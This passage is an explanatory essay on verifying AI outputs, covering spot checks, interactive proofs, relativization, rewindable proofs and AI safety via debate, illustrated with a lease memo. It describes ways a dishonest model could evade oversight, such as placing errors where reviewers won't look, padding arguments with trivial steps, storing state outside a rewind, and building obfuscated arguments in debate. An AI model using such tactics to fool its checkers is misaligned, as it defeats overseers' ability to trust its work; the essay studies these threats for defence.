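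A language model's arithmetic is also a formally specified computation. *Sable* (2026) presents a proof system for showing that a particular model produced a particular text, but such a proof doesn't show whether the text is true.

Nobody has a checking relation for the lease memo's legal advice, so a prover has nothing to encode. Asking a lawyer doesn't supply such a relation, because equations don't describe how the lawyer reaches an opinion.

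Adding redundancy to the model's prose, for instance by having it restate every claim in 20 ways, doesn't reproduce what the Hadamard code does. In the code, arithmetic ties each entry to all the others, so a prover can't change one entry without breaking rules that the verifier can test. No such rules tie 20 paraphrases of a false claim to the other 999 steps, and the paraphrases can all agree with one another and still be wrong.

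Step-by-step grading of a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, resembles a PCP only in that each verdict concerns a small part of the text. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores a whole chain by multiplying the scores of its steps, each of which estimates the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are. If step 500 of 1,000 is false and the remaining 500 follow validly from it, those 500 all deserve full marks by this definition, even though their conclusions may all be wrong. The error affects only the score of step 500, so a grader that misses it there won't catch it in a later step. This is a real possibility, since *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes subtle errors in long, informal reasoning as particularly hard to detect.

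Formalising part of the reasoning makes that part easier to check. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates the steps of a chain of thought into logic so that a solver can check whether they are valid, and leaves the premises in ordinary language for people or other systems to assess. A prover could in principle encode the translated steps as a PCP. For the lease memo, this might cover the inference from "the lease has a break clause that applies from March" to "the tenant may leave in March", but not whether the lease has such a clause or whether the translation is faithful.

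### What a spot check of prose does guarantee

A random sample of steps still bounds the fraction that are bad. If a fraction β of the steps are bad and the reviewer recognises a bad step on sight, then k random checks all miss them with probability at most (1 − β)^k. If at least 14% of the steps were bad, 20 checks would find one at least 95% of the time. If at least 1% were bad, 299 checks would be enough for the same 95% chance.

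These numbers don't depend on the length of the text. A sample of 299 steps gives the same bound for an argument of a million steps as for one of 1,000. In this respect a spot check is as good as a PCP. But in a PCP, a large fraction of the possible checks must fail if the claim is false, whereas a false conclusion in prose may need only one bad step.

The bound depends on how the reviewer picks the steps. A model that can predict which steps the reviewer will read can put its errors elsewhere, so the reviewer should choose at random after the model has finished writing. The bound also depends on how the argument is divided into steps, which is normally up to the model. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is false. A reviewer who checks 20 random steps will find the false one 20% of the time. If the model adds 900 true but trivial steps, the same number of checks will find it only 2%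 of the time, although the argument is no better. Padding doesn't help a prover in the Hadamard construction, because adding true equations leaves the chance that a random sum is false at one half.

Reviewers also fail to recognise some bad steps. If a reviewer has an independent 50% chance of recognising each one, the bound from 20 clean checks doubles from 14% to 28%. If the reviewer never recognises a certain kind of error, the checks put no limit on how common it is.

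A bound on the fraction of errors is most useful when each error does a small, separate harm. A shop that has a model write 10,000 product descriptions might reasonably accept a 1% error rate and correct mistakes as customers report them. But a single misreading in the lease memo could leave the client owing a year's rent. If the memo's advice rests on 50 steps and one is false, a lawyer has to read 48 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

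## Checking with a black-box judge

A lawyer who reads only some of the lease memo's steps can easily miss a false one. The lawyer could also question the model, and interactive proofs can establish claims for which nobody knows a short written certificate. But the most powerful interactive proofs evaluate the claim at points where a lawyer's judgment is undefined. No protocol with a single prover avoids this problem for every possible judge, though since July 2026 researchers have found several that work under extra assumptions.

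### Turning a formula into a polynomial

PSPACE is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP. In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. A polynomial-time verifier can therefore question a single untrusted prover and confirm, for example, that a graph has no 3-colouring.

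The proof uses arithmetization, which replaces a logical formula with a polynomial that has the same values whenever the variables are 0 or 1. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial also has values at other numbers. Those values have no logical meaning, but the verifier can use them to catch errors.

Suppose a prover claims that exactly three of the four possible assignments satisfy "x or y". If p(x, y) = x + y − xy, the claim is that the four values of p add up to 3. The verifier can check this with the sum-check protocol, here in arithmetic modulo 101:

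1. The prover sends the polynomial g(x) = p(x, 0) + p(x, 1), which is x + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 7. The prover sends h(y) = p(7, y), which is 7 − 6y, and the verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = g(7) = 8.
3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 5, and works out p(7, 5) from the formula. The result is −23, which matches h(5).

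A prover who claims that four assignments satisfy the formula has to send a wrong g, because the right one gives 3. Two different polynomials of degree one agree at no more than one of the 101 points, so the wrong g matches the right one at the random x with probability at most 1/101. If they differ at x, the prover has to send a wrong h as well, which goes undetected with probability at most 1/101. The total probability of error is below 2%, and a larger prime makes it smaller.

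With 100 variables, the verifier goes through 100 rounds instead of adding up 2^100 values. The claim that a graph has no 3-colouring has the same form, since it means that the number of satisfying assignments is zero. To cover all of PSPACE, Shamir's proof adds steps that stop the degree of the polynomials from growing too large.

### A formula that contains a judgment

Now suppose the formula includes a question to a lawyer. Let x mean that the tenant gave written notice and y that the tenant has paid the rent. Let J(x, y) be 1 if the lawyer thinks a tenant in that position may leave early, and 0 otherwise. A prover makes a claim about how many of the four cases satisfy "(x or y) and J(x, y)". The protocol runs as before until the last step, where the verifier needs J(7, 5). The lawyer can't supply this value, because the question only makes sense when x and y are each 0 or 1.

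The verifier could define the missing value by fitting a polynomial to the lawyer's four real answers. If the lawyer says yes only when both facts are true, the polynomial is xy and its value at (7, 5) is 35. If the lawyer also says yes to a tenant who gave notice but owes rent, the polynomial is x and the value is 7. The value depends on all four answers, so the verifier has to ask for all of them. With 100 facts, that means 2^100 questions. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard reason why sum-check fails when a formula contains calls to an oracle. The algebra behind the PCP theorem has the same weakness.

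### Results that hold for every oracle

A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already shown in 1988 that, with a certain oracle, some problem in coNP has no interactive proof.

The claim "this oracle answers no to every 100-bit question" shows why. Suppose some protocol lets an honest prover convince the verifier of this claim when it is true. Now suppose the oracle instead answers yes to one question, chosen at random. A dishonest prover can send the same messages the honest prover would have sent, and a verifier who asks the oracle 1,000 questions has less than a 1 in 10^27 chance of finding the "yes". The lease memo's claim that no contrary case exists has the same form if only a lawyer can tell whether a case is contrary. There are far fewer than 2^100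 published cases, but a lawyer would still have to read them, and questioning the model can't replace that.

Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute proposed in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. People can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a formula and evaluate it at numbers other than 0 and 1. Irving and Marshall called their proposal a heuristic, partly because they had not defined precisely what counts as a non-relativizing result. They limited it to settings where something like a human does the verifying, and they would welcome a useful exception, since non-relativizing methods are often more powerful. They also described relativizing as necessary but not sufficient. Giving everyone the same oracle represents the limits of human judgment but not those of the machine.

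Whether a method relativizes can also depend on what the checker can ask the oracle. Aaronson and colleagues recount a dispute in the early 1990s over whether Cook's translation of a computation into small, separately checkable steps relativizes. Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani showed that the method fails for a checker with too little memory to put a long question to the oracle. Fortnow showed that it works if the checker has suitable access. A lawyer who sees the memo one sentence at a time is limited in a similar way to the first checker, because some steps make sense only alongside the whole lease.

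Some protocols do relativize. Aaronson and colleagues constructed one for every problem that a quantum computer can solve quickly, using two provers who cannot communicate. It relies on an exponentially long table that describes the quantum computer's state after each step. An oracle call only changes the signs of entries in this table, so the verifier can check a randomly chosen entry with one oracle call. Other researchers have since found an oracle for which no single-prover protocol covers all of these problems.

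### Why no protocol works for every judge

A more modest goal is to check a computation that the verifier could carry out alone, but with fewer questions to the judge than doing so would take. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that even this is impossible in general. The proof uses a random oracle, which answers each new question by tossing coins and repeats that answer if asked again. For any time limit t, some t-step computation with such an oracle has no protocol in which the verifier's number of questions grows more slowly than t.

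Suppose, for example, that the computation asks the oracle 50 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yes answers is odd, so that changing any one answer changes the output. A dishonest prover picks one of the 50 questions at random, pretends the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves exactly like an honest prover. The verifier can detect this only by asking the oracle that question. If it asks q of the 50, it sees nothing wrong with probability at least 1 − q/50, and then it has to accept, because it would accept an honest prover who sent the same messages. An error of at most 5% therefore requires 48 questions, just as a lawyer had to read 48 of the memo's 50 steps.

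Cryptography doesn't help here. It normally assumes that a cheating prover lacks the computing power to break a code, but the cheating prover here needs no more power than an honest one. Barbara and colleagues also proved that, for computations that check a certificate, the prover's messages can't in general be much shorter than the certificate, even if the verifier can ask many questions.

The theorem rules out a protocol that treats the lawyer as a black box and works for every computation. But a lawyer's answers are not coin tosses, and the theorem does not rule out a protocol that exploits some regularity in them.

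### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

The impossibility proof relies on a computation whose output can change when a single answer changes. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) therefore considered computations without this property. They call a computation ε-robust if, on every input, changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers leaves the output the same. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition counts only the changed answers, not the new questions that follow from them. The output must therefore stay the same even when a single wrong answer changes the rest of the questions.

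With a robust computation, the verifier can proceed roughly as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and commits to a list of every question and answer.
2. The prover shows by an ordinary proof system that the output follows from the listed answers. This part contains no calls to the judge, so arithmetization works.
3. The verifier picks about 1/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the judge.

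If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, so the probability that k random checks all miss them is at most (1 − ε)^k. For k = 2/ε, this is at most 14%. If ε is 1%, 299 checks bring it below 5%, as they do in a spot check of prose.

A sample of judgments with no errors supports a stronger conclusion here than in prose, because a small fraction of wrong judgments can't change the output and the proof system covers every other step. The prover also can't lower its error rate by adding trivial steps, because the verifier knows in advance which computation the prover has to run.

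The prover must not be able to change its list after learning which entries the verifier asks for. If the input alone determines all the questions, the verifier can use an ordinary interactive proof to check that the prover has reported the selected questions correctly. This fails when second-round questions depend on first-round answers. The verifier has seen only a few of those answers, and an efficient check shows only that the second-round questions follow from some list close to the true one. There may be many such lists, and the prover could choose the one most useful to it.

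Chen and colleagues solve this with checksums, which the prover sends at the start. Suppose there are seven first-round answers, at positions 001 to 111, and the prover could change at most one without being caught. The checksum is the digit-by-digit sum, modulo 2, of the positions where the answer is yes. If those positions are 011 and 101, the checksum is 110. Any two different lists that are each within one change of the true list differ from each other in one or two positions, so their checksums always differ. These three bits therefore stop the prover from switching between nearly correct lists, though they don't show that the list is correct.

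In these protocols the verifier's running time still grows with the number of judgments. A second version avoids this by having the prover commit to its list with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is very hard to match with a different list. The verifier then runs in time roughly proportional to the input length plus 1/ε, but the guarantee holds only against provers that run in polynomial time.

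Chen and colleagues found another exception that needs no robustness. It applies when the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any point. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so a prover can't change one answer and leave the rest alone. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding all its questions and another encoding all the answers, and the verifier tests them at one random point. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2^128 elements, false answers pass this test with probability below 1 in 10^30.

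One can extend any database to such a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so somebody trustworthy has to compute it. A lawyer can't answer queries at random points. The paper presents this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### Restoring a model to a saved state

A verifier who controls the computer running the model has a simpler way to stop the model from adjusting its answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) introduced rewindable interactive proofs, which let the verifier return the prover to an earlier state and continue from there.

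The linearity test for the Hadamard code, which checks whether two entries add up to a third, shows what this achieves. If the verifier asked a model for the three entries in turn, the model could give arbitrary values for the first two, return their sum as the third and pass every time. If the verifier instead saves the model's state before the first question and restores it before each of the others, the model has no record of the earlier questions. Each answer can then depend only on the question being asked, so the model's answers to all possible questions form a fixed table, which the verifier can treat as a proof written in advance.

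The soundness error is therefore no larger than it would be with a written proof. An older way to get the same effect uses a second prover, who can't communicate with the first and must repeat one of its answers, but the guarantee is weaker. If a rewindable proof has an error of 1/3 and involves 20 questions, the general conversion to two provers guarantees only that the error is at most 97%.

For a robust computation, the prover encodes its claimed oracle answers and a record of every step. The verifier reads a few symbols of the encoding to check that the record is valid, assuming the oracle answers are correct. It then samples some oracle calls, recovers the question and claimed answer for each from the encoding, and checks the answer by querying the oracle directly. The number of oracle queries is again proportional to 1/ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's time depends only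 on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, and an honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation. The protocol uses no cryptography.

These figures exclude preprocessing, in which the verifier reads the whole description of the computation and stores a summary. A step like this is unavoidable in general, because two computations that differ in one operation can give different outputs. Preprocessing takes time roughly proportional to the size of the computation, so it is worthwhile when a user runs the same computation on many inputs. For a single memo, the user would save the lawyer's time but little computing time.

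The guarantee also fails if a dishonest model can store anything outside the saved state. An agent that can write to a file could record the first two positions and look them up when the third question arrives. The verifier also has to restore every such file and the model's source of randomness. Guan and colleagues don't count the work of saving and restoring, but a real system has to copy the model's state before every question.

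### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tried their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes only six pixels of an image as input and predicts the correct digit 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and output whether more than half of the predictions were a given digit. They used 50 images and between 2^8 and 2^26 oracle calls per image, with a soundness error of 2^-40.

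| Oracle calls in the computation | Median calls by the verifier | Time to run the computation directly | Verifier's time, relative to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46 times |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17 times |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 times |

The number of calls hardly changes because the robustness hardly changes. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32, so typically about 80% of the classifier's answers named the winning digit. With ε = 0.31, the verifier needs 77 samples to make 0.69^k smaller than 2^-41, its share of the total error.

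The verifier becomes faster than direct computation at about seven million oracle calls. The threshold is this high because the researchers stored the classifier's answers in a table, where each lookup takes a fraction of a nanosecond. With a slower judge, the threshold would be much lower. A person who needs a minute for each question would take about 128 years to answer 67 million of them, but 80 minutes to answer 80. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation at the larger sizes.

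The experiment measured the resources the protocol used, while the protection against dishonest provers rests on the proof. The researchers also made the case easier by choosing images whose computations had a robustness of at least 1/8 at the smallest size. They could calculate the robustness only because they had all the answers. A majority vote doesn't need the protocol. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could estimate the result without a prover by sampling about as many views as it already checks.

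In a second experiment, they replaced the cryptography in Flock, a fast proof system for ordinary computations, with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain comes from a lower security target, which is enough because a cheating prover gets one attempt per run and can't retry in private. They also question whether oversight should depend on cryptographic assumptions, which AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then still under review, and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works only if those results are correct.

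These protocols assume that an honest prover knows the judge's answers, and in the experiment the prover looked up all of them. With a human judge, a model would have to predict what people would say. If its predictions are wrong 1% of the time, it has only a 46% chance of passing 77 checks in a row. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but the model's error rate would still have to be well below ε.

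### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids the need for robustness by having the judge sign every answer with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the judge gave that answer to that question. The prover then proves that it holds a complete set of signed answers from which the output follows, and the verifier never queries the judge. Predicted answers carry no signature, so people would have to answer every question themselves. This works better for a laboratory that has already run its tests than for a lawyer with little time.

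Chiesa and colleagues were mainly concerned with privacy. Suppose a company wants to convince a partner that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. The partner can't ask the laboratory about the molecule without submitting it. They proved that for some computations of this kind, every correct protocol with an unsigned oracle lets the verifier learn a valid secret with substantial probability. This holds even if the verifier is allowed to run for far longer than the computation takes, and adding a second, competing prover doesn't change it. If the oracle signs its answers, the prover can keep the molecule, the questions and the answers hidden.

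The next table compares the single-prover protocols, ignoring logarithmic factors and the overhead of reducing the error. Here d is the number of rounds of questions that depend on earlier answers.

| Protocol | Main assumption | Verifier's questions to the judge | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with checksums | ε-robust computation | d/ε | Any prover |
| Chen and colleagues, with hashing | ε-robust computation | 1/ε | Polynomial-time provers |
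| Chen and colleagues, low-degree | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Polynomial-time provers |
| Guan and colleagues | ε-robust computation, complete rewinding | 1/ε | Any prover the verifier can rewind |
| Chiesa and colleagues | Honest signer | 0 | Polynomial-time provers |

### Are real tasks robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when the oracle represents human judgment. People make mistakes, so an output wouldn't mean much if a few wrong answers could change it. The researchers suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, can make many tasks robust.

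Many important tasks are not robust as they stand. One of the paper's examples is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If a contract has 1,000 passages and all are correct, changing the verdict on one changes the output, so ε is below 1/1,000 and sampling does not reduce the verifier's work. The lease memo is similar, because misreading one clause can reverse its advice. The client still has to decide whether to move out, even if such advice is arguably unreliable anyway.

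Asking several people about each passage makes the individual verdicts more reliable but doesn't make the computation robust in the required sense. Suppose five people judge each of the 1,000 passages and the majority decides. Changing the output then takes three changed answers out of 5,000 instead of one out of 1,000, so the critical fraction falls and the verifier needs more samples. No general method can turn every computation into a robust one that a verifier can check with few questions, because that would contradict the theorem of Barbara and colleagues.

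A looser standard sometimes helps. "Fewer than 5% of the passages are bad" is a robust claim about a contract with 1% or 20% bad passages, but not about one with 4.9%. A user who doesn't know the true figure can't tell whether the claim is robust. Testing with random noise doesn't establish robustness either, because the definition covers the most damaging choice of changed answers. In the MNIST computation, changing a random 35% of the answers would usually leave a majority of 80% intact, but changing 35% chosen from the winning side would overturn it.

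The definition also compares the prover's answers with the judge's, not with the truth. If the judge makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind, the protocol confirms an output based on those mistakes.

The protocols are most useful for computations that tolerate errors but are too complicated to estimate from a sample. Suppose a model runs a statistical analysis on 100,000 human judgments about customer complaints, and its conclusion would stay the same however 1% of them were changed. A user could have people check about 300 of the judgments and rely on the proof system for the calculation. To use the protocols for the lease memo, somebody would first have to find a way to produce legal advice that doesn't depend on any single clause.

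## Debate between two provers

A lawyer who can't read every step of a lease memo could ask a colleague to argue against it. If the memo gets a clause wrong, the colleague points to that clause, and the lawyer only has to check that one. AI safety researchers have proposed checking language models in the same way, with two models as opposing provers and a person or weaker model as the judge. The theorems about debate hold for any judge, and some cover computations whose result a single wrong answer can change. But they assume that one of the two provers is honest and good at finding flaws.

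### Taking turns

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on a zero-sum game. Two models, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

Suppose Alice says that a lease allows the tenant to leave early. Bob replies that clause 14 allows this only if the tenant owes no rent. Alice produces a receipt for the last payment. The judge has to read only that clause and the receipt. If Bob is good at debating, his failure to raise a better objection is evidence that the rest of the lease contains none.

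This exchange has the same form as a logical statement with alternating quantifiers. Alice can win if there is a statement such that, for every reply from Bob, there is a further statement from her, and so on, until the judge says yes. A problem in NP has only the first "there is", because a yes-answer needs just one certificate that the verifier accepts. Every problem in PSPACE can be written in the longer form with a polynomial number of turns, so a polynomial-time judge can settle any of them by watching two perfect players. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice who can't judge the moves can still count the score at the end.

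One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 0 to 15, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to split the range in half and give a number for each half. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob chooses a half where she is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

| Range | Actual number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
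| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge checks the additions and sees that 15 is not prime. If the debate covers all numbers of up to 100 bits, it takes 100 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

### Why any judge will do

The sum-check protocol fails with a black-box judge because it ends with a question about a meaningless case, such as (7, 5). A debate always ends with an ordinary case that the judge can answer. The debate theorem therefore relativizes, meaning it holds for any black-box judge, as long as the questions are short enough for the judge to read.

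A second prover also overcomes the two obstacles that stop a single prover. If Alice falsely claims that an oracle answers no to every 100-bit question, Bob names a question whose answer is yes, and the verifier asks it. If she lies about whether 50 questions have an odd number of yes answers, Bob asks all 50 and names an answer that she misreported, so the verifier asks only that question instead of 48.

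The theorem guarantees that an honest and able prover arguing for the correct answer wins against any opponent. That prover is Alice when the claim is true and Bob when it is false. If Alice lies and Bob misses the lie or keeps quiet about it, the theorem does not guarantee a correct outcome.

### Pointing to one step

With a second prover, the verifier doesn't need to check random steps of a computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use a method called cross-examination:

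1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, a network of simple logic operations with two inputs each.
2. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The verifier reads Bob's number, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs.

Numbering the gates of a circuit with 2^30 gates, about a billion, takes 30 bits. The verifier therefore reads 33 bits in total, and for a circuit of any size s it reads log₂ s + 3. Bob can also point to the final gate to show that Alice's record contradicts her claim. If Alice made no mistake, he has nothing to point to.

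A PCP verifier reads a constant number of bits of the proof, but it also reads the whole claim, which isn't counted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every input bit the verifier looks up, so their number, which grows with the computation, is not directly comparable with that constant. By their count, no constant is enough for a question that depends on all n input bits. A verifier that looks up ℓ bits, choosing each position based on earlier answers, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Random choices hardly help, since a verifier with an error of up to one third still needs at least log₂ n − 3 lookups.

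The verifier in a debate also makes no error if the honest prover plays well, while a single reading of a PCP may miss a false claim half the time. Alice can write an ordinary record, without the algebraic encoding that makes PCPs unusable with a black-box judge.

The paper's conclusion mentions "around 20 queries" for an input of a million bits, whatever the problem. Twenty is roughly the minimum for a question that depends on every bit, but the general theorem allows any constant multiple of log₂ n. For example, if checking the original debate takes a circuit with n² gates, the method uses about 43 queries for an input of that size.

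Cross-examination can also mean questioning separate copies of a debater. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in debates between people, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. If the debater is a model, one can save a copy when it makes a statement and ask that copy what it meant, without revealing how the debate continued. This resembles the rewinding that Guan and colleagues use with a single prover. When the provers have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

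### Provers with limited time and judges who disagree

Bob has to count the primes himself to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and no real model could do that for 100-bit numbers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore restricts debate to computations that the provers can carry out and write down in full. Bob repeats the computation and points to a wrong step. The honest prover needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time, and the verifier asks the judge a constant number of questions. Debate suits a contract with 1,000 passages, even if one bad passage spoils the whole contract, because Bob only has to name that passage.

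People don't all give the same answer to a question, so the paper also covers judges who say yes with some probability. One example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning, in which Alice leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. She has to state what fraction of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three quarters. If Bob disputes this, the verifier puts the question to many people and compares the result with her figure. The full protocol goes through the computation one bit at a time:

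1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two, dropping any whole part. The bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. Neither can control the outcome, because each number comes from a separate copy of its author.
3. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. The verifier then asks the judge the same question r times, and Alice loses if the fraction of yes answers is too far from her figure.
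4. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the result.

The verifier can't detect very small errors in Alice's probabilities, and over a long computation such errors could add up to a wrong result. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that changing the judge's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. K is about 1 for a computation that queries the judge on one randomly chosen question and outputs the answer. K can be about 1,000 for a computation that approves a contract only if the judge approves all 1,000 passages.

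The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and r to 192 × d² × ln 100. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million answers. One person who took a minute over each answer would need 38 years to settle one dispute. Because r grows in proportion to K², K = 10 requires about two billion answers. The theorem still guarantees only that the verifier accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. Getting both errors down to 1% by majority vote takes about 130 debates.

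These constants come from one version of the proof, and the paper's Lean version uses different ones. But the requirement would be demanding even with better constants, because the verifier has to detect a difference of about 1/600 between two probabilities, which takes a great many samples. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, the verifier needs only one answer to settle the dispute.

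### Flaws that neither prover can find

Writing everything down may also be impossible, because a model may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to produce, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. Alice and Bob could instead split the argument into parts and examine only one part at each level, as they do with the primes, but Bob then has to know which part is wrong.

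Barnes and Christiano found that the honest debater often can't find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In their debates about physics questions, dishonest debaters could build arguments containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In a simple version, Alice claims that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. Bob can find 83 and object to the second part. If the number has 2,048 bits instead, a fast test can show both of them that it is not prime, but Bob may have no practical way to find a factor. He then knows that one of Alice's two statements is false but not which one. If he guesses, his chance of reaching the false statement halves at each level and is about one in a million after 20 levels.

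A judge might reject this argument because everyone knows that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, and Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct one. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that this claim supports the answer. After doing this many times, the debater either is defending something true or has many plausible false claims to build on.

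Rejecting every argument in which Bob says he suspects a hidden flaw wouldn't help, because a dishonest Bob can say this about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater defends and the other says is flawed, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide correctly. They concluded that we can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there were one, because the argument is small or because it fails only if it contains many flaws.

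### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob an easier job. Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the part she picked until they reach a question for the judge. Alice earns points when Bob contradicts his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, or when the judge contradicts his last estimate in that direction.

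Suppose Alice claims that a large composite number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that one range contains a factor but can't tell which, so he gives each a 10% chance. Alice can't tell either, and will probably pick a range with no factor. Bob's estimate for that range is wrong by only 10 percentage points, so Alice earns little and can no longer succeed by hiding the flaw from both of them.

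An honest prover can score badly even with a sound argument. If Alice's argument has ten necessary steps, Bob can give each step a 10% chance of being false and reject the conclusion, although each estimate is only slightly wrong. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a good score only if her argument is ρ-stable, meaning that errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its parts change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. Instability doesn't help a wrong argument succeed, so this restriction makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe.

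The 2025 preprint of this work had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the July 2026 version as coauthors. The corrected theorem holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's, so training has to let him adapt to her. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is about a billion for ten parts. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it relies on a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it.

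### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's probabilities with random checks. Alice splits her claim into parts, says which are true, and shows that her conclusion follows by a rule everyone accepted beforehand. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a part at random for the next round.

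For example, suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says two thirds of them do. If the assumption is not justified, at most half really do, so she is lying about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one paper at random from the two thirds she listed. The chance that she lied about it is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, which is 1/4.

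Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. One lie could create this majority, so checking one of the 50 at random might catch it only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check them all to be sure. The protocol lets him reject the argument instead.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each part gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the parts. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies form such a set, because correcting them changes the conclusion. Bob can therefore pick a part with probability proportional to its weight and hit a lie with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing where the lies are.

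If 66 of 99 papers are said to support the claim, it loses its majority only if at least 17 of those 66 answers are reversed. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is about 3.9. If the conclusion also requires one dataset to be genuine, the dataset gets a weight of 1, ρ rises to about 4.9, and Bob checks the dataset about one time in five. The single-prover protocols for ε-robust computations sample all answers equally. They would need on the order of 100 checks here, since one wrong answer in 100 can change the result.

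If the argument has d levels, Bob reaches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each debate. If each claim has q parts, checking everything takes q^d judgments. The next table compares the two methods for five levels with 99 parts per claim.

| Rule and claim at every level | ρ | ρ^5 | q^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides, 66 of 99 said to be true | 3.9 | 882 | 9.5 billion |
| Majority decides, 50 of 99 said to be true | 50 | 312.5 million | 9.5 billion |
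| All 99 must be true | 99 | 9.5 billion | 9.5 billion |

In the first row, running about 2,640 debates with one judgment per debate gives a 95% chance of catching a false claim. In the last row, the protocol saves nothing. That row applies to the claim that a number has no factor in any of 99 ranges, and to a contract in which every passage must be correct.

The guarantee applies to each individual question. An honest prover's best strategy also stays the same whatever the other prover does, which should make training easier than with prover-estimator debate. The class of arguments is the same as in prover-estimator debate, since ρ measures the same property as ρ-stability.

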